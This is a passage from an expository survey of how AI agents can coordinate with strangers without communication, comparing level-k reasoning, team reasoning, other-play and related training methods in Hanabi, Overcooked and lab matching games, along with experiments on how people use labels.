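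This amplification is useful to an agent because a small survey might be enough to show which option people favour, without measuring by how much. But it also makes small errors dangerous. If the designer believed that level-0 players leaned 55% towards heads when they leaned 55% towards tails, the agent would match about 10% of people instead of 90%. Level-k also predicts that people will choose whatever option they would pick without thinking, which may not be the easiest one for a pair to single out. Picking and guessing experiments use that difference to test level-k against team reasoning.

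In a one-shot matching game, the agent does not need to know how many steps the person takes. Camerer and colleagues prove that in a cognitive hierarchy, once players at some level choose their part of an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, players at every higher level do the same. If a level-1 player names heads, a level-5 player does too. The agent's main problem is to model level-0 players correctly.

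### What the model gives an engineer

A cognitive hierarchy gives an agent the probability that a person will choose each option, whereas team reasoning, when it applies, gives the agent a plan. The agent can multiply each probability by the payoff and choose the option with the highest result. In the four-card game with uniform level-0 players and *τ* = 1.5, the model predicts that people choose the nine about 5.6% of the time and each ten about 31.5% of the time. The agent's expected payoff is then 0.50 for the nine and 3.15 for a ten. If the designer gets new data, the agent can re-estimate *τ* and repeat the calculation.

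The model has only one number to estimate, *τ*, and it does not vary greatly between games. Camerer and colleagues estimated it separately for 60 games of several types. The median was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The researchers suggest 1.5 as a default for a game nobody has studied.

They also measured what the forecasts were worth in money. For each of five sets of experiments, they estimated *τ* from the other four and calculated what a player would have earned by responding to the model's forecast. They compared this with what the participants actually earned and with what someone who knew everyone's choices could have earned. The model's forecasts captured between 17% and 71% of the difference between those two amounts. Forecasts from Nash equilibrium captured at most 39%, and in one set a player who used them would have earned less than the participants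 did.

This is probably the best argument for building the model into an agent, since it measures what an agent needs from a theory of people. But the five sets were matrix games and market-entry games in which players had only payoffs to guide them, so the result is little evidence of how people use names and colours. The model also fitted badly in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, where many people chose the equilibrium option even though no number of steps from a random level-0 would lead to it.

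The cognitive hierarchy can also explain why larger groups coordinate less well. Suppose each player chooses between a safe option, which always pays *x*, and a risky one, which pays 1 if everyone chooses it and nothing otherwise. A level-1 player assumes that the others choose at random. With one partner, she expects the risky option to succeed half the time, so she takes it if *x* is below 0.5. With two partners, she expects it to succeed a quarter of the time, so she takes it only if *x* is below 0.25. If *x* is 0.4, pairs should mostly take the risk and groups of three mostly should not. Camerer and colleagues note that the safe outcome becomes more common in larger experimental groups. A team reasoner who was sure of her partners would take the risk in both cases.

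### Agents that model a person's reasoning

The agents built on these ideas mostly play games with many moves, where each player can watch the other. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) used a matching game of this kind in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*. A person and an agent move around an eight-by-eight grid and cannot talk to each other. Each has a star and a triangle to choose from, and they score if both reach the same shape without colliding.

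To model level-0, the unthinking person, Yu and colleagues recorded 190 people walking to assigned goals and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network predicted 79% of moves in new data, compared with 45% for the assumption that people take the shortest path. Their level-1 person watches the agent, assumes that it moves like a level-0 human, and uses Bayes' rule to infer its goal. They then trained an agent by trial and error with simulated level-1 people, which in effect made it a level-2 player.

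They paired each of 400 people with one of five agents. The level-2 agent did significantly better than all the others, including one trained to expect level-0 people and two trained with varied populations of artificial partners. In simulations, it scored 0.77 with partners who inferred its goal, against 0.66 for the next best agent. But with simulated partners who paid no attention to it, it scored 0.58, against 0.63 for the agent designed for such partners. Overestimating the partner's reasoning therefore lowered the score by 0.05, less than the 0.11 gained when the assumption was right.

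The level-2 agent may have succeeded partly because its movements were easy to read. In a separate test with 300 people, observers identified the goals of agents that made no effort to be clear only 55% to 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Observers did much better with agents trained to reveal their goals to a level-1 observer. None of the five agents in the final experiment was trained only to make its goal obvious, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from modelling the person's beliefs in full.

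Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025), in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, had less success with a similar idea. In their game, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building. Sometimes they save more people by going to the same room, where the firefighter can hold back the flames, and sometimes by splitting up. The players have to learn from the results which choice is better.

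Their agents use instance-based learning, a theory of how people decide from memory. An agent stores each past choice with the room's features and the outcome. It values a new option as a weighted average of past outcomes, *V* = Σ *P*ᵢ*u*ᵢ. The weight *P*ᵢ on outcome *u*ᵢ is larger if the memory is recent or the situation is similar. The level-1 agent learns only from its own choices. The level-2 agent runs a copy of the level-1 agent to predict its partner's choice, then chooses the room that goes best with that prediction.

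In simulations, a level-1 agent and a level-2 agent worked together better than two agents of the same level, especially when they needed to split up. This advantage disappeared when a person replaced one of the agents. Seow and colleagues analysed 194 participants, who never saw their partner's choices, a restriction meant to keep them at level 1. On a scale where the best possible result is 1, teams averaged 0.64 with the level-2 agent and 0.65 with the level-1 agent, compared with 0.54 with a random partner and 0.86 with an optimal one.

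The level-2 agent's model of its partner was too crude. Even at the end of the experiment, the standard memory model predicted at most 65% of people's choices between two options. When Seow and colleagues adjusted the model to each person afterwards, it reached 80% within the first 15 rounds. In simulations with the adjusted models, the level-2 agent regained some of its advantage in rounds where the players had to split up. But the simulations replayed people's earlier choices, so the simulated people could not react to the agent. The participants may also have reasoned about their partner despite not seeing the partner's choices, in which case the agent was wrong about their level of reasoning as well as their memory.

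The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results suggest that an agent gains little from an extra level of reasoning if the level below is inaccurate. Yu and colleagues based their level-0 on a large set of human moves, and it still predicted 73% of moves in their final experiment.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, built the levels without human data. They used a version of the cooking video game *Overcooked* in which neither player can finish a dish alone. They started with a set of fixed robot policies as level 0, trained simulated humans to adapt to them, and then trained the final robot to work with those simulated humans. They froze each stage while training the next, so the robot and its partners could not develop a private convention together, as agents do in self-play. Other researchers have trained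 agents level by level in Hanabi.

The final robot succeeded in 90% of attempts with eight unfamiliar adaptive partners, compared with 57.5% for the next best method. The level-1 partners had learned to wait until the robot showed which recipe it was making, and the level-2 robot had learned to commit to a recipe first. Agents trained by other methods kept switching between recipes as both sides tried to adapt. No people took part, so whether the result applies to them depends on whether real cooks also wait.

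### When two depths do not fit together

Even agents that reason perfectly well can switch this way. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows this with agents built on a large language model. Two agents repeatedly choose A or B, and each earns 5 points whenever their choices differ. Suppose both have just chosen A.

- A level-0 agent looks only at the last round. Its partner chose A, so it switches to B.
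- A level-1 agent expects a level-0 partner to switch to B, so it stays with A.
- A level-2 agent expects a level-1 partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

If a level-0 agent meets a level-1 agent, the level-0 agent switches and the level-1 agent stays, so they coordinate at once. Two level-0 agents both switch, end up together at B, and switch back. Two level-1 agents each wait for the other to move. A level-0 agent and a level-2 agent also fail, because both switch. When the agents could see only the previous round, pairs one level apart earned the maximum of 75 points over 15 rounds, and all other pairs earned nothing.

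Raising one agent from level 1 to level 2 ruins its partnership with a level-0 agent, so the failure isn't due to a lack of intelligence. It also depends partly on the game. When Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the agents' choices more random, mismatched pairs scored between 35 and 66 points, because more combinations succeeded and chance could break a deadlock. In a one-shot matching game with a salient option, all agents at level 1 or above choose the same option. The problem can return if a matching game is repeated, because two players who have just failed to match may each copy the other's last choice and fail again.

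Mu and colleagues' solution is an agent that estimates its partner's level during play. It simulates three partners, at levels 0, 1 and 2, and tracks how well each predicts the real one. One version always uses the simulated partner with the fewest mistakes. The other picks one at random, with each simulated partner's weight falling by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) after each of its mistakes. With partners of a fixed level, both versions averaged at least 70 of the 75 points.

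Two agents of the first kind earned nothing together in this game, because each kept adjusting to the other in the same way. Two of the second kind averaged 64 to 68 because of their randomness. Mu and colleagues did not test either version with people. More importantly, the method needs a few rounds of evidence, and an agent that has to choose a card once with a stranger has none from which to estimate the stranger's level.

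### Whether researchers choose level-0 to fit the results

Level-k's predictions depend on how level-0 is defined, so a critic can say that researchers pick whichever version gives the right predictions. Defenders of level-k reply that level-0 should be simple enough to carry over from one game to another. Their main example is a hide-and-seek game in which one player hides a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and another player opens one box. In equilibrium both choose at random, but across several versions of the game, 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose the third box or its equivalent.

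Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri explained this with a level-0 player who favours the B and the two end boxes. A level-1 hider avoids those boxes and uses the third one, and higher-level seekers look for her there. The model added only one yes-or-no parameter, for whether the B or the ends were more salient. The same distribution of levels also accounted for players' early choices in a card game with a similar structure, although Crawford and Iriberri had to set the salience parameter again. They argue that level-0 carries over between games because it contains no strategy, which would change with every new set of payoffs.

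Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior*, tested this more stringently by using the same labels in three games: one in which players try to match, one in which they try to differ, and hide-and-seek. If level-0 behavior depends only on the labels, it should be the same in all three games. This implies predictions that can be tested without deciding in advance which label is salient, and the results did not confirm them. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also warn that finding parameters that fit the data is weak support for the model, because false positives are likely.

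Crawford disputed the critics' interpretation of the results in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* (2018). Crawford and colleagues had already partly answered the criticism in their earlier survey. They argued that a level-1 player thinks naively about how others will respond to a particular game, so her idea of them can differ between tasks with the same labels. That is plausible as psychology, but it weakens the case for building level-k into AI agents, because if level-0 can change with the task, an agent cannot learn it in one game and rely on it in the next.

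The hide-and-seek model gives some reason for caution, because it fitted the choices well with what was probably the wrong level-0. Crawford and Iriberri estimated that the end boxes were more salient than the B. A later experimenter recorded teammates discussing the same game, and their messages suggested that the B was far more salient, which Crawford and colleagues concede is more plausible. The two assumptions about salience can lead to similar behaviour in hide-and-seek, but in a matching game an agent that mistook the ends for the most salient boxes would go to the wrong box.

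## The case for rules that ignore labels

Team reasoning and level-k both require the designer to guess how a stranger sees the options. If people reason as a team, the agent has to know how they describe the options. If they reason in levels, it has to know which option an unthinking person would favour. Some researchers avoid the guess by assuming nothing about human psychology. Their agent follows a rule that any careful reasoner could work out from the structure of the task, meaning the available actions, their outcomes and their rewards. The rule ignores names, colours and positions, so it doesn't matter if the partner sees them differently.

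### What structure alone can settle

*Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2017) uses logic to work out how far this approach can go. It studies games in which the players all win or all lose. The players may come "from completely different cultures, or even from different galaxies". They share no conventions, but everyone knows the structure of the game and that the others want to win.

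A rule is structural if renaming the options or the players never changes its advice. Two options are equivalent if some renaming swaps them and leaves the game as it was. A structural rule can't favour one equivalent option over another, so a player should avoid such options if she and her partner could lose by picking different ones.

Suppose Ann has three options and Bob has five. Ann's option A wins with one of Bob's options, B wins with either of two others, and C wins with either of the remaining two. A level-1 player in Ann's position, who expects Bob to choose at random, would pick B or C because each wins with two of his five options. But B and C are equivalent, and so are the four options that go with them. If Ann chooses between B and C and Bob chooses among those four, they win half the time. If Ann chooses A and Bob chooses the option that goes with it, they always win, and both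 can find this pair without using labels.

Goranko and colleagues point out that if players could use names to order the options, they could win every such game by agreeing beforehand to choose the first winning combination in alphabetical order. Strangers have no such agreement.

### Other-play and the lever game

Hu and colleagues built the same idea into a training method, other-play. It starts from the symmetries of a task, which are the ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave everything else unchanged. Formally, a relabelling *φ* is a symmetry if, for every state *s*, next state *s*′, action *a* and observation *o*,

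*P*(*φ*(*s*′) | *φ*(*s*), *φ*(*a*)) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

*R*(*φ*(*s*′), *φ*(*a*), *φ*(*s*)) = *R*(*s*′, *a*, *s*)

*O*(*φ*(*o*) | *φ*(*s*), *φ*(*a*)) = *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*)

Here *P* is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, *R* is the reward, and *O* is the probability that a player observes *o*. For example, if a robot's goal is in the exact middle of a room, swapping left and right is a symmetry, as long as the swap also applies to the robot's "move left" and "move right" actions. In Hanabi, the five card colours are interchangeable, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 symmetries.

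Self-play looks for the pair of policies, *π*¹ and *π*², with the highest expected score *J*(*π*¹, *π*²). Other-play looks for the pair with the highest value of

E[*J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²))]

where E is the average over all symmetries *φ*, each equally likely. In practice, the training program relabels each player's view of the task at random in every game. An agent then gains nothing from a convention like "blue means discard", because its partner may see blue as red.

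Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a larger version of the four-card game. Two players each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine. In other-play, the symmetries are all the ways of rearranging the nine equal levers. If the agent always pulls the third lever, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. The tenth lever has no equivalent, so relabelling leaves it in place, and two agents that pull it score 0.9 every time.

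This is the *x*/*n* calculation from team reasoning, with the labels removed. Both methods can be written as the same three steps:

1. Put options that the players cannot tell apart into one class.
2. Value a class of *n* options that each pay *x* at *x*/*n*, because the players can only match within it by chance.
3. Choose the class with the highest value.

For the levers, the values are 1/9 and 0.9/1. The methods also agree about mixed plans. If an agent pulls the odd lever with probability *q* and otherwise pulls one of the nine, its other-play score is 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9. The formula for team reasoners in the four-card game has the same form. Hu and colleagues don't discuss team reasoning, so this comparison rests only on the arithmetic.

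A team reasoner first sorts the options by how she and her partner describe them, while other-play first sorts them by the symmetries of the task as the designer has specified it. With the one hock bottle and four claret bottles, a team reasoner who notices the shapes chooses the hock bottle. If the designer specified only the payoffs, all five bottles are interchangeable and other-play agents match one time in five. Even with a rule that ignores labels, the designer therefore has to decide which features count as labels, and including shape in the specification assumes that the partner notices it too.

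The argument for other-play also depends on the partner. Hu and colleagues show that if one designer uses it, the other can do no better than to use it too. But an agent that pulls the odd lever earns nothing with a partner trained by self-play. With a person, the odd lever is the better choice if the probability that she pulls it is above 10/91, or about 11%, assuming she is equally likely to pull each of the other nine. That threshold is low, although a person who chose completely at random would fall just short of it, at 10%.

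### Other-play in Hanabi

Other-play had its first hard test in 2020, in the card game Hanabi. Self-play agents averaged 2.52 points with new partners. When Hu and colleagues added other-play, that average rose to 15.32, and the agents' scores with their own training partners hardly changed. Another group of agents were also trained to predict whether each of their cards was playable. They averaged 17.65 with new partners without other-play and 22.07 with it.

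Shuffling the colours does not prevent every private convention. One other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so other-play does not penalise it, but a partner from another training run has no way to know it.

In the test with members of a board game club, two different people played each shuffled deck, one with the other-play agent and one with the self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two. Players still ran out of permitted mistakes in 45% of their games with the other-play agent, about half the rate with the self-play agent.

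This is good evidence that arbitrary conventions hurt an agent's play with people. It is weaker evidence on whether an agent should ignore labels in general. Hanabi players have little reason to treat red differently from blue, so ignoring the colours probably does an agent almost no harm. But in a game like heads or tails, the labels are the only clue the players have.

### Training all the levels at once

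Hu and colleagues also tried to train Hanabi agents by level-k. Their level-0 agent played at random, and they trained each higher level as a best response to the finished agent below it. Over ten levels, the best average score with new partners was 6.87, at level 9, and the score fell to 2.05 at level 10. A cognitive hierarchy, in which each agent trained with all the levels below it, never scored above 2.48. Hu and colleagues wrote that this was unsurprising in hindsight, since such methods must fail in the lever game. A level-1 agent there has nine equally good responses to a random partner. If it settles on one lever, the level-2 agent learns to pull the same lever, but a separate training run may settle on a different one.

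Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, made level-k work by training all the levels at once. They first trained five levels in sequence, for 24 hours each, and found that the agents had learned the quirks of a fixed partner. The level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. With these unfamiliar partners, the share of games lost through too many mistakes rose from 0.4% to 19.8%.

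In the new version, all five levels trained together for 24 hours, and each one regularly received an updated copy of the level below. Each agent's partner kept changing and was fairly random early on, so the agent had to use the facts of the game rather than rely on the partner's quirks. The level-5 agent averaged 23.47 with its own level 4 and 23.16 with level-4 agents from other runs. Pairs of level-5 agents from separate runs averaged 22.14, up from 17.17 when the levels were trained in sequence. Cui and colleagues then trained one more agent as a best response to the whole hierarchy, with most weight on the top two levels. This agent averaged 23.29 with its counterparts from other runs.

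Cui and colleagues' agents scored far more than the earlier attempt's 6.87 even when trained in sequence, so something in their set-up besides training the levels together must also have helped.

Other-play needs a list of the task's symmetries, which can be very hard to compute for a complex task. Level-k training needs only a random level-0 that every designer uses:

- The level-0 agent acts at random, so its hints reveal nothing about what it wants its partner to do.
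- The level-1 agent therefore learns to use only the literal content of a hint, such as "these two cards are blue".
- The level-2 agent learns to give hints that are useful to a partner who takes them literally.

A random player treats all colours alike, so agents at higher levels have no reason to prefer one colour. If each level has only one best response, level 0 determines all the higher levels, and designers who have never met will produce compatible agents. The method fails when several responses are equally good, as in the lever game.

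Cui and colleagues used level-k to train agents, so their results are not evidence that people reason in levels. However, their final agent scored 16.59 when paired with a proxy trained on human games, while an other-play agent scored 8.55.

### Giving no meaning to arbitrary signals

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, also starts from a random player. It trains a new policy on the assumption that a reference policy took all past actions and the new policy will take all future ones (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*). If the reference policy is random, the agent cannot read a hidden message into its partner's past actions. The designer can then repeat the process with the new policy as the reference, which builds up levels much as level-k does.

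A small game from the original work on off-belief learning shows the effect. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can stop for 1 point or guess the animal, which gains the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong.

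With self-play, Alice and Bob agree on what the light means and earn 10. But a separately trained Bob may have learned the opposite meaning, and then he always guesses wrong and they lose 10. With off-belief learning, Bob assumes that Alice set the light at random, so he learns nothing from it. Alice does better to show him the pet. They then earn 10 − 3 = 7, and each would earn the same with any other partner who reasons in this way.

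In Hanabi, off-belief learning eventually reached an average score of 24.30 with partners from other training runs. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, beat this with an ordinary training algorithm and one unusual setting. Such algorithms often give the agent a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so that it keeps exploring. When they raised the weight on this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05, the average with partners from other runs rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while the average with training partners fell only from 24.51 to 24.48. After training, the agent always takes the action to which it gives the highest probability.

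They also proved that if the weight is high enough, an idealised version of the training always leads to the same policy, which treats symmetric options alike. But that policy is not always good. When they raised the penalty for showing the pet from 3 to 8, the best plan that ignores labels was still to show it, for a payoff of 2. The agents instead ended the game for a payoff of 1, because Bob acted partly at random and Alice could not rely on him to guess correctly even after he had seen the pet.

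The method should fail in the lever game for a similar reason. Against a partner who chooses almost at random, each of the nine equal levers has an expected payoff of about 0.1, and the odd lever about 0.09. An agent under a high bonus therefore learns to favour the nine equal levers, like a level-1 player, and matches a new partner only by chance. A near-perfect average in Hanabi does not guarantee that an agent can solve this much simpler problem.

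### When two rules are equally good

Hu and colleagues' argument assumes that other-play picks out one best policy. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that it sometimes does not. They first gave the problem a precise form, the label-free coordination game:

1. Each designer receives the same task under randomly chosen labels.
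2. Each designer uses a learning algorithm to train a full team on that version, then keeps only the agent for one role.
3. The agents from different designers play the original task together, and every designer receives their score.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the best single algorithm to recommend to all the designers when they share a method of reasoning but no names for actions or observations.

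Suppose three cards pay 10, 10 and 5. Picking a ten is worth 10/2 = 5, the same as picking the five, so the two plans tie under other-play. If each designer's training settles on one of the plans with equal probability, the two agents follow different plans half the time and earn nothing. When their plans match, they earn 5 on average. Overall they average 2.5, half of what they would earn if they agreed on either plan.

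Treutlein and colleagues use a game with two levers and two rounds. Players score 1 if they match in a round and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's choice after the first round. In the first round, they can only choose at random. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either plan has an expected total of 0.5. But if one player repeats after a match and the other switches, they fail to match in the second round, and their expected total is −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties between equally good plans may explain why other-play agents in Hanabi lost more than 8 points when they changed partners.

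Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking function to other-play, which gives every policy a score that does not depend on labels. Each designer trains several policies by other-play and keeps the one with the highest score. In the experiments, a neural network with random but fixed weights provided the scores, and each designer chose from up to 32 policies. Agents from separate runs then came close to the best possible result. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that this method is an optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem.

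Treutlein and colleagues concluded that their solution counts against the problem they had just solved, because designers who share a randomly generated scoring function have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to rule out. They would let designers share general ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

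Some tie-breaking rules seem natural, such as repeating a choice that has just worked. But for the cards that pay 10, 10 and 5, one sensible designer might prefer the plan that is certain to match, and another the plan with the bigger prize. Goranko and colleagues had similar difficulty separating rational principles from conventions. One of their examples is a rule to choose options that win in a prime number of ways, which ignores labels completely but which nobody would expect a stranger to follow.

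Researchers also have to decide how freely to relabel a task. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how to choose between equilibria ignores labels too. Treutlein and colleagues applied it informally to a two-round game with ten levers. The theory allows the levers to be relabelled separately in each round, so two players who chose the same lever in the first round can't identify it in the second and have to choose at random. Other-play keeps the labels fixed throughout the game, so the players can repeat their choice, as almost any two people surely would.

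### People do use labels

The main objection to all these methods is that people use labels, often very successfully. In Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle, an agent that ignores the labels picks a side at random and matches half of the respondents, while an agent that says "heads" matches 86%. With the sixteen squares, picking at random matches about 6% of people, while ticking the upper left corner matches 59%.

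Hu and colleagues set focal points aside because they define zero-shot coordination as a problem in which the players share no meaningful labels. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) also rules them out, on the ground that the parties have no common labels for states and actions. That assumption is reasonable for two robots whose makers numbered their actions differently, but it is false for a person and an agent looking at the same screen with the words "heads" and "tails" on it.

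The best defence of ignoring labels is that it limits the damage from a wrong guess. An agent that picks uniformly at random among *n* equally good options matches with probability 1/*n*, whatever the person's habits. An agent that chose tails because its designer wrongly believed people prefer it would have matched only 14% of Schelling's respondents. But the guarantee is worth little when there are many options. If an agent has good reason to think people favour one option, even slightly, it will match more often by choosing that option.

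### Learned symmetries and shared attention

Two more recent methods aim to fix weaknesses in other-play. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) widen the set of relabellings and let the agent discover them. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling that turns any of the best self-play policies into another that is just as good, even if the relabelled task differs from the original. In one of their examples, two players are rewarded immediately if they both choose the first option and one step later if they both choose the second. Swapping the options changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not an ordinary symmetry, but it is an expected return symmetry because the total reward stays the same.

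To find such relabellings, each designer trains several self-play policies, freezes them, and searches for changes to their actions and observations that keep the scores high, then uses these relabellings in other-play. In Hanabi, agents that used 11 learned relabellings averaged 21.64 with new partners, compared with 8.61 for agents that used all 120 colour symmetries. Other-play had scored much higher than 8.61 with other training algorithms, so the size of this gain depends heavily on the algorithm. In the cooking game OvercookedV2, the average with new partners rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the average with training partners fell from 162 to 28, and this fall accounts for most of the agents' gain in consistency.

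The method still fails in the game with two levers and two rounds, because no relabelling of levers turns "repeat" into "switch". With three levers, the problem disappears. Players who matched in the first round repeat their choice, since they could not agree on which of the other two levers to switch to. Players who chose different levers both switch to the one that neither has pulled.

Expected return symmetries also don't help an agent use the labels that people use, and if anything, they lead it to ignore more. Two people could easily coordinate on the option that pays immediately, but an agent trained with these symmetries treats the earlier and later payments as interchangeable.

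Benintendi and colleagues instead give the agents something new to coordinate on. They point out that preventing bad conventions still leaves an agent with no way to choose when several options are equally good. Their method, MATE, adds shared visual attention to other-play. Each agent receives a map of where its partner was looking a moment ago, and training rewards it for looking at the objects its partner will look at next.

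Benintendi and colleagues tested the method in a game where two agents must pick the same card out of five. The agents deliberate for seven steps, then each chooses privately. Other-play agents matched at the chance rate of one in five. MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% with new ones, as their attention gradually settled on the same card. When the researchers removed the relabelling, the map of the partner's attention, or the training signal that ties attention to objects, agents with new partners fell to chance.

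The comparison favours MATE, because the other-play agents received no information about their partners during the seven steps, so it mostly shows the value of a communication channel. The advantage was smaller in OvercookedV2, where partners can already watch each other work. MATE agents averaged 132 with new partners there, against 117 for other-play and 125 for the high-bonus method of Forkel and colleagues.

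Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners, and they leave open whether a person could read the agent's attention or the agent could read a person's. An eye-tracker might give an agent something similar to the map, but the agent would still need several moments in which both sides could react. In the four-card game, the players cannot see each other and choose only once, so MATE has no signal to use.

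## What people do with options they have never seen

An agent that uses labels to coordinate needs to know how people use them when the options are unfamiliar. On a list of words, team reasoning and level-k predict different choices only if the favourite, the word most people would name without much thought, is not also the odd one out.

For example, when the options are Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, level-k leads to Ferrari if that is the favourite, while team reasoning may lead to Ford, the only ordinary make. When the options are Ferrari, Ford, Fiat and Toyota, both could easily lead to Ferrari.

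### Picking, guessing and matching

To test level-k on a list like this, a researcher has to know what an unthinking person would choose. Bardsley and colleagues measured this instead of assuming it, using a method that Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden had published in 1994. Participants faced lists of options in one of three treatments:

- In the pick treatment, they choose any item they like.
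- In the guess treatment, they try to guess what a picker chose.
- In the coordinate treatment, they try to choose the same item as a partner.

The pickers represent level-0 players and the guessers represent level-1 players. Bardsley and colleagues assumed that a player at a higher level thinks everyone one level down shares her opinion of what pickers favour. She therefore chooses the option she would have guessed, so coordinators as a group should make much the same choices as guessers.

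This comparison doesn't require a prior theory of salience. Pickers may like Ferrari because it is famous, fast or red, but level-k makes the same prediction in each case. If many coordinators choose an item that few people pick or guess, this version of level-k is wrong about them. The comparison therefore answers much of the complaint that researchers choose level-0 to fit the results.

When coordinators choose like guessers, the result is less informative than when they choose differently, because either theory could explain it. A team reasoner who finds no better rule may decide that the pair should choose the item most people would expect a picker to choose. She then makes the same choice as a level-k player.

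### Lists of words in two cities

Bardsley and colleagues ran one experiment in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, England, with different lists of words. The normalised coordination index, for which 1 means no better than chance, came out as follows:

| Experiment | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.82 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.20 |

In Amsterdam, guessers agreed with one another only a little more than pickers did, so people had no common idea of what a picker would choose. Coordinators still matched 82% more often than chance, which suggests they were following something other than a guess about pickers. In Nottingham, guessers agreed about twice as often as chance, and coordinators matched only slightly more often than guessers.

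The index measures how much people agreed, not what they agreed on. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) reports the choices for one list from each city. The Dutch participants saw Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% of guessers named Mannheim, less than the 20% expected from random guessing, so at least one of the capitals must have been a more popular guess. But 44% of coordinators chose Mannheim, the only town on the list that is not a capital. It is hard to see how they could have settled on it by predicting a partner's first inclination.

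The English participants saw Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. This list also has an odd one out, as Calais is the only town that is not a capital, but 51% of guessers and 61% of coordinators named Paris. Level-k easily explains this result, but a team reasoner might also have chosen Paris, because "name the most popular city" is a good rule when half the players already expect Paris to be the favourite. The Nottingham result is therefore weaker evidence against team reasoning than the Amsterdam result is against level-k.

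An agent with a fixed rule would have done badly in one of the two cities. If it always picked the odd one out, it would have matched 44% of coordinators in Amsterdam but at most 39% in Nottingham, where naming Paris would have matched 61%. If it always named the most likely favourite, it would have done well in Nottingham, but in Amsterdam it would have named one of four capitals that attracted an average of 14% of coordinators each.

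### The four-card game with real players

Bardsley and colleagues also gave people number tasks, in which they could tell the options apart only by their payoffs. These included the running example, where team reasoning leads to the nine and level-k with a uniform level-0 leads to the tens. Bardsley and colleagues considered another level-0 player, who doesn't understand what the payoffs are for but prefers bigger numbers, as someone might prefer the name "Porsche" to "Volkswagen". Level-k with this level-0 player also leads to the tens.

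In Amsterdam, over 60% of people chose the option that was best for the team in every task of this type. In Nottingham, only 23.9% of choices were for that option, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

Almost nobody in the Nottingham group chose the odd card at close to the group's average rate. The 44 people, with six tasks each, chose it 63 times in total. Eight of them made 46 of those choices, out of a possible 48. The other 36 chose it only 17 times, or in 8% of their tasks, whereas choosing at random would have produced about 43. So the group probably contained a small minority who consistently chose as a team reasoner would, and a large majority who avoided the odd card almost as consistently.

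The difference between the two groups is large enough to change an agent's best choice. If 60% of people choose the nine and the others spread evenly over the three tens, the nine is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 to the agent and a ten is worth 0.4 × 10/3, or about 1.33. At the Nottingham rate of 23.9%, the nine is worth 2.15 and a ten is worth 2.54. That rate is only slightly below the threshold of about 27% at which the nine becomes the better choice.

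The Amsterdam result strongly supports team reasoning but does not prove it, since level-k also predicts the nine if level-0 players favour the odd card.

### Whether the tasks or the people made the difference

The two experiments used different lists as well as different people. Dutch participants might reason differently from English ones, or the Amsterdam lists might have led people to look for the odd one out while the Nottingham lists led them to look for a favourite.

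Bardsley and colleagues used a follow-up questionnaire to investigate the difference. From the answers, they concluded that people's reasoning is "sensitive to the decision context", and that the difference had more to do with the wording of the tasks than with the population. To them, the participants seemed able to recognise which way of thinking suited each problem.

This explanation is plausible for the lists of words, since Paris is a natural favourite in one of the examples above, and no capital stands out as much in the Amsterdam list. But a questionnaire is weaker evidence than an experiment that pays similar people to match on different lists.

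The number tasks are harder to explain, because they contain no names of cars or cities to prompt either way of thinking. The explanation has to include a spillover from the word lists. People who were used to looking for the odd one out would keep doing so with numbers, and people who had been looking for favourites would pick the biggest number. This is a conjecture, but later experiments provide some evidence on it.

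### How famous names get in the way

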